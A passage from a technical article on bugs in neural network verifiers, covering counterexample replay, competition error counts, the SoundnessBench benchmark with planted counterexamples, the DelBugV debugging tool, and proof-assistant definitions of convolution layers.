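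Replay catches many import errors, but only those that lead to a false counterexample. If the verifier flattened the running example column by column and ONNX Runtime flattened it row by row, the verifier would report the image with rows of 0.9, 1.1, 0.1, −0.1. ONNX Runtime would return scores of 8 and 6, and the organisers would reject the answer. If an import error instead leads to a false proof, there is no counterexample to replay, and the error is discovered only if another tool finds a real one.

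In the 2026 regular track, the organisers counted 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and at most 14 from any other tool. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. The counts don't separate false proofs from badly reported counterexamples, so they are a poor measure of soundness.

ACT, another entrant, checks more directly by running sample inputs through the network and comparing the results with the bounds it calculated. If applied to every layer, this check would immediately expose the wrong one-sided padding, because a true pre-activation of 3 lies far outside a bound of −2 ± 0.2.

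### Hidden counterexamples and smaller failing networks

Comparing tools doesn't expose an unsound proof when none of them can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team's tool reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant could refute any of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

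Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks whose counterexamples they know in advance. For half the images in a synthetic data set, they pick a random change within the budget $\epsilon$ and a random wrong class. One part of the training loss pushes the network to give the altered image that wrong class, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would make the counterexample easier to find. The other part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else.

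These two aims conflict, and at first the training had difficulty converging. It worked better once Zhou and colleagues trained against attacks from several recent rounds instead of only the latest one. Afterwards they ran a stronger attack and dropped every image whose counterexample that attack found. They planted no counterexamples in the other half of the images, so developers can't assume that every instance is false.

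The benchmark has 26 networks, some of them convolutional, with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Two of the benchmark's developers, Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi, have also worked on α,β-CROWN. The 2026 competition included a smaller version with two networks and 60 instances. Its networks include two-dimensional convolutions, dense layers, ReLUs and flattening but no max-pooling, so this version would not reveal errors in a verifier's max-pooling code. A verifier that makes no false claim on the benchmark may still be unsound on other networks.

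When a verifier fails on a large network, its developers have to find the cause. DelBugV, a tool by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks the network and, after each simplification, checks the faulty verifier against a second one that answers correctly. Its main step replaces every ReLU in a layer with 0 or the identity, whichever matches the ReLU's behaviour on a known counterexample. DelBugV can then merge the linear layers on either side into one without changing the network's output on that counterexample.

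For convolutional layers, DelBugV builds the unrolled matrix, then merges it with the next layer. If the bug is in the verifier's convolution code, this step should make the error disappear, and DelBugV will reject the step. A convolution that remains in the final network therefore suggests that the bug is in that code. On failures of four tools from the 2021 competition (Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum), DelBugV reduced the size of the networks by 96.8% on average.

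DelBugV needs a second verifier when the faulty tool reports a false proof, and there is a small risk that a simplification makes the second verifier fail instead of the faulty one. If the tool reports a false counterexample, an ordinary forward pass is enough to show the error.

### Definitions that a theorem prover can check

Layer definitions can be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument about them. CheckINN does this in Imandra, a theorem prover whose language is also executable OCaml code. Desmartin and colleagues define a convolution as the product of the kernel with each submatrix of the image in turn, and their code returns an error if the kernel is larger than the image. The output has $h-k+1$ rows, which means the stride is 1 and there is no padding. A user would have to add the running example's border of zeros beforehand.

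CheckINN can prove structural properties, which hold for every network that meets some condition, and the robustness of a single trained network. Imandra proves structural properties, such as monotonicity for a class of fully connected networks, by induction over the layers. Desmartin and colleagues also formulate and prove structural properties of convolutional networks. To prove robustness, they use Imandra's solver Blast, which handles only integers and only small networks.

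Proofs over integers apply to a network with integer weights and inputs, so they don't transfer to the floating-point network that a developer originally trained. But if the developer deploys the integer version, rounding is no longer a problem, because adding integers in any order gives the same sum as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers, to avoid floating-point errors. The user still has to trust Imandra and the code that imports the weights, and check that the deployed layers match CheckINN's definitions.

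TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Conv*, a module for the proof assistant Lean, does include padding and stride. It defines the unrolled matrix, the repeated bias vector, interval bounds for a convolution, and CROWN bounds for a convolution followed by a ReLU. Each result's type includes the size formula from the start of the running example, so Lean rejects a program that passes a feature map of the wrong shape to the next layer.

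This check establishes only that the shapes fit together. It takes separate theorems to prove that the bounds contain every possible output and that the unrolled matrix computes the same function as the convolution. Type checking can also miss import errors in channel order, because a flattened map has the same length whether its channels come first or last.

Such a theorem would also be about TorchLean's definition of a convolution, which someone has to compare with PyTorch's or ONNX's. TorchLean uses a single padding number for all four sides, so no value gives the right result for TensorFlow's one-sided padding in the stride-2 example. The importer would have to add the extra row and column to the image first, and the user would have to trust that it added them on the correct side.
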